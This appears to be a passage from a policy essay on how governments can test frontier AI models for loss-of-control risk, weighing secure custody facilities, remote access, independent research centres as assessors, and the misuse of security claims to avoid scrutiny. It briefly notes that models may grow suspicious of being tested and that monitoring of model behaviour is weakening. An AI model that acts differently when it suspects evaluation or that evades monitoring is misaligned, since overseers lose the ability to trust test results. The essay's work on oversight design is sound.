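Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, makes the best case for building secure facilities early. No existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and a government that waits until it urgently needs one will be years too late. Nevo wants the tools and pilot sites ready for use even if officials don't deploy all of them immediately. In an emergency, a small site could also hold a model that turns out, after training, to be too dangerous for ordinary protection.

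This is a good reason to build a pilot site, but not to postpone testing until it opens, because developers will release several generations of models in the meantime. The full-scale facilities are even harder to justify for oversight, since an overseer doesn't need to train models. If governments build them to protect the country's AI in general, an overseer could ask for a small part of one.

Improving remote access is the cheapest way to answer most of the open questions about loss of control. In the 30-day example, it also leaves more than twice as much testing time as custody with new tools. However, the overseer has to trust the developer. For a steerable endpoint, this includes trusting that the developer has suppressed the model's suspicion. On-site inspections could reduce the need for trust, and so could secure enclaves once they can hold the largest models.

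To get secure space sooner, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors under the executive order. These independently run organisations do long-term research for the government. The proposal names MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure sites, technical staff and experience with the agencies that run the review. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for federal use.

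An extra assessor adds time and expense, which the proposal describes as manageable. That is probably true for the buildings and staff, but less certain for the hardware, because suitable chips are scarce in accredited buildings. If a centre takes its own copy of the weights in addition to the government's, it also creates one more copy that could be stolen. The proposal works best where the centre holds the only copy outside the developer, or reviews the NSA's methods and results without handling the weights.

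The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department, which would appoint them, is a major customer for frontier AI and is still in court with Anthropic. The centres could catch technical errors that nobody outside the NSA can catch now, which would be an improvement even if the public never saw the results. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access, which would remove some of the secrecy at almost no risk.

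People who would accept shallower tests before release can argue that even deep tests are becoming less reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says such tests are still necessary but can't be the centre of efforts to control AI. It recommends relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing permission. This approach makes sense for a minor update to a model that testers already know well.

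Monitoring can't fully replace the missing tests, though. It depends on people being able to see what a model is doing, an ability that UK AISI finds is weakening. Some harm may also happen before anyone notices. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before the first stage of any release.

It seems most sensible to improve remote access now, and to use a research centre or pilot site for the few tests whose questions are too secret to send to a developer. Shallow tests can cover minor updates. The case for custody would be stronger if inspectors repeatedly failed to reconcile remote test results with a developer's records, or if developers refused to provide deeper access.

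### When security becomes a pretext

Developers and agencies can both use security to avoid scrutiny. A developer can call any internal measurement too sensitive to share, and an agency can classify a test that went badly. According to Stan, the coalition that wants the White House to publish its framework argues that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

The record of government breaches supports the usual argument that the danger of theft is real. An overseer that treated every refusal as an excuse could force developers to send weights to places that can't protect them. But the danger justifies only restrictions that address a specific method of theft, not withholding an answer that the developer could give safely by another route.

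Apollo Research proposes a rule that would make it easier to judge a company's refusal to grant access. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that another method works as well. A developer that won't release activations or run the overseer's analysis on its own servers should have to explain what a thief could learn from the resulting score.

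The same rule could apply to an agency that keeps its results secret. It could withhold its test questions but publish which risks it tested, what kind of access it had and for how many days. If a developer or a security rule prevented a test, the agency should list that risk as untested so that readers don't assume the model passed.
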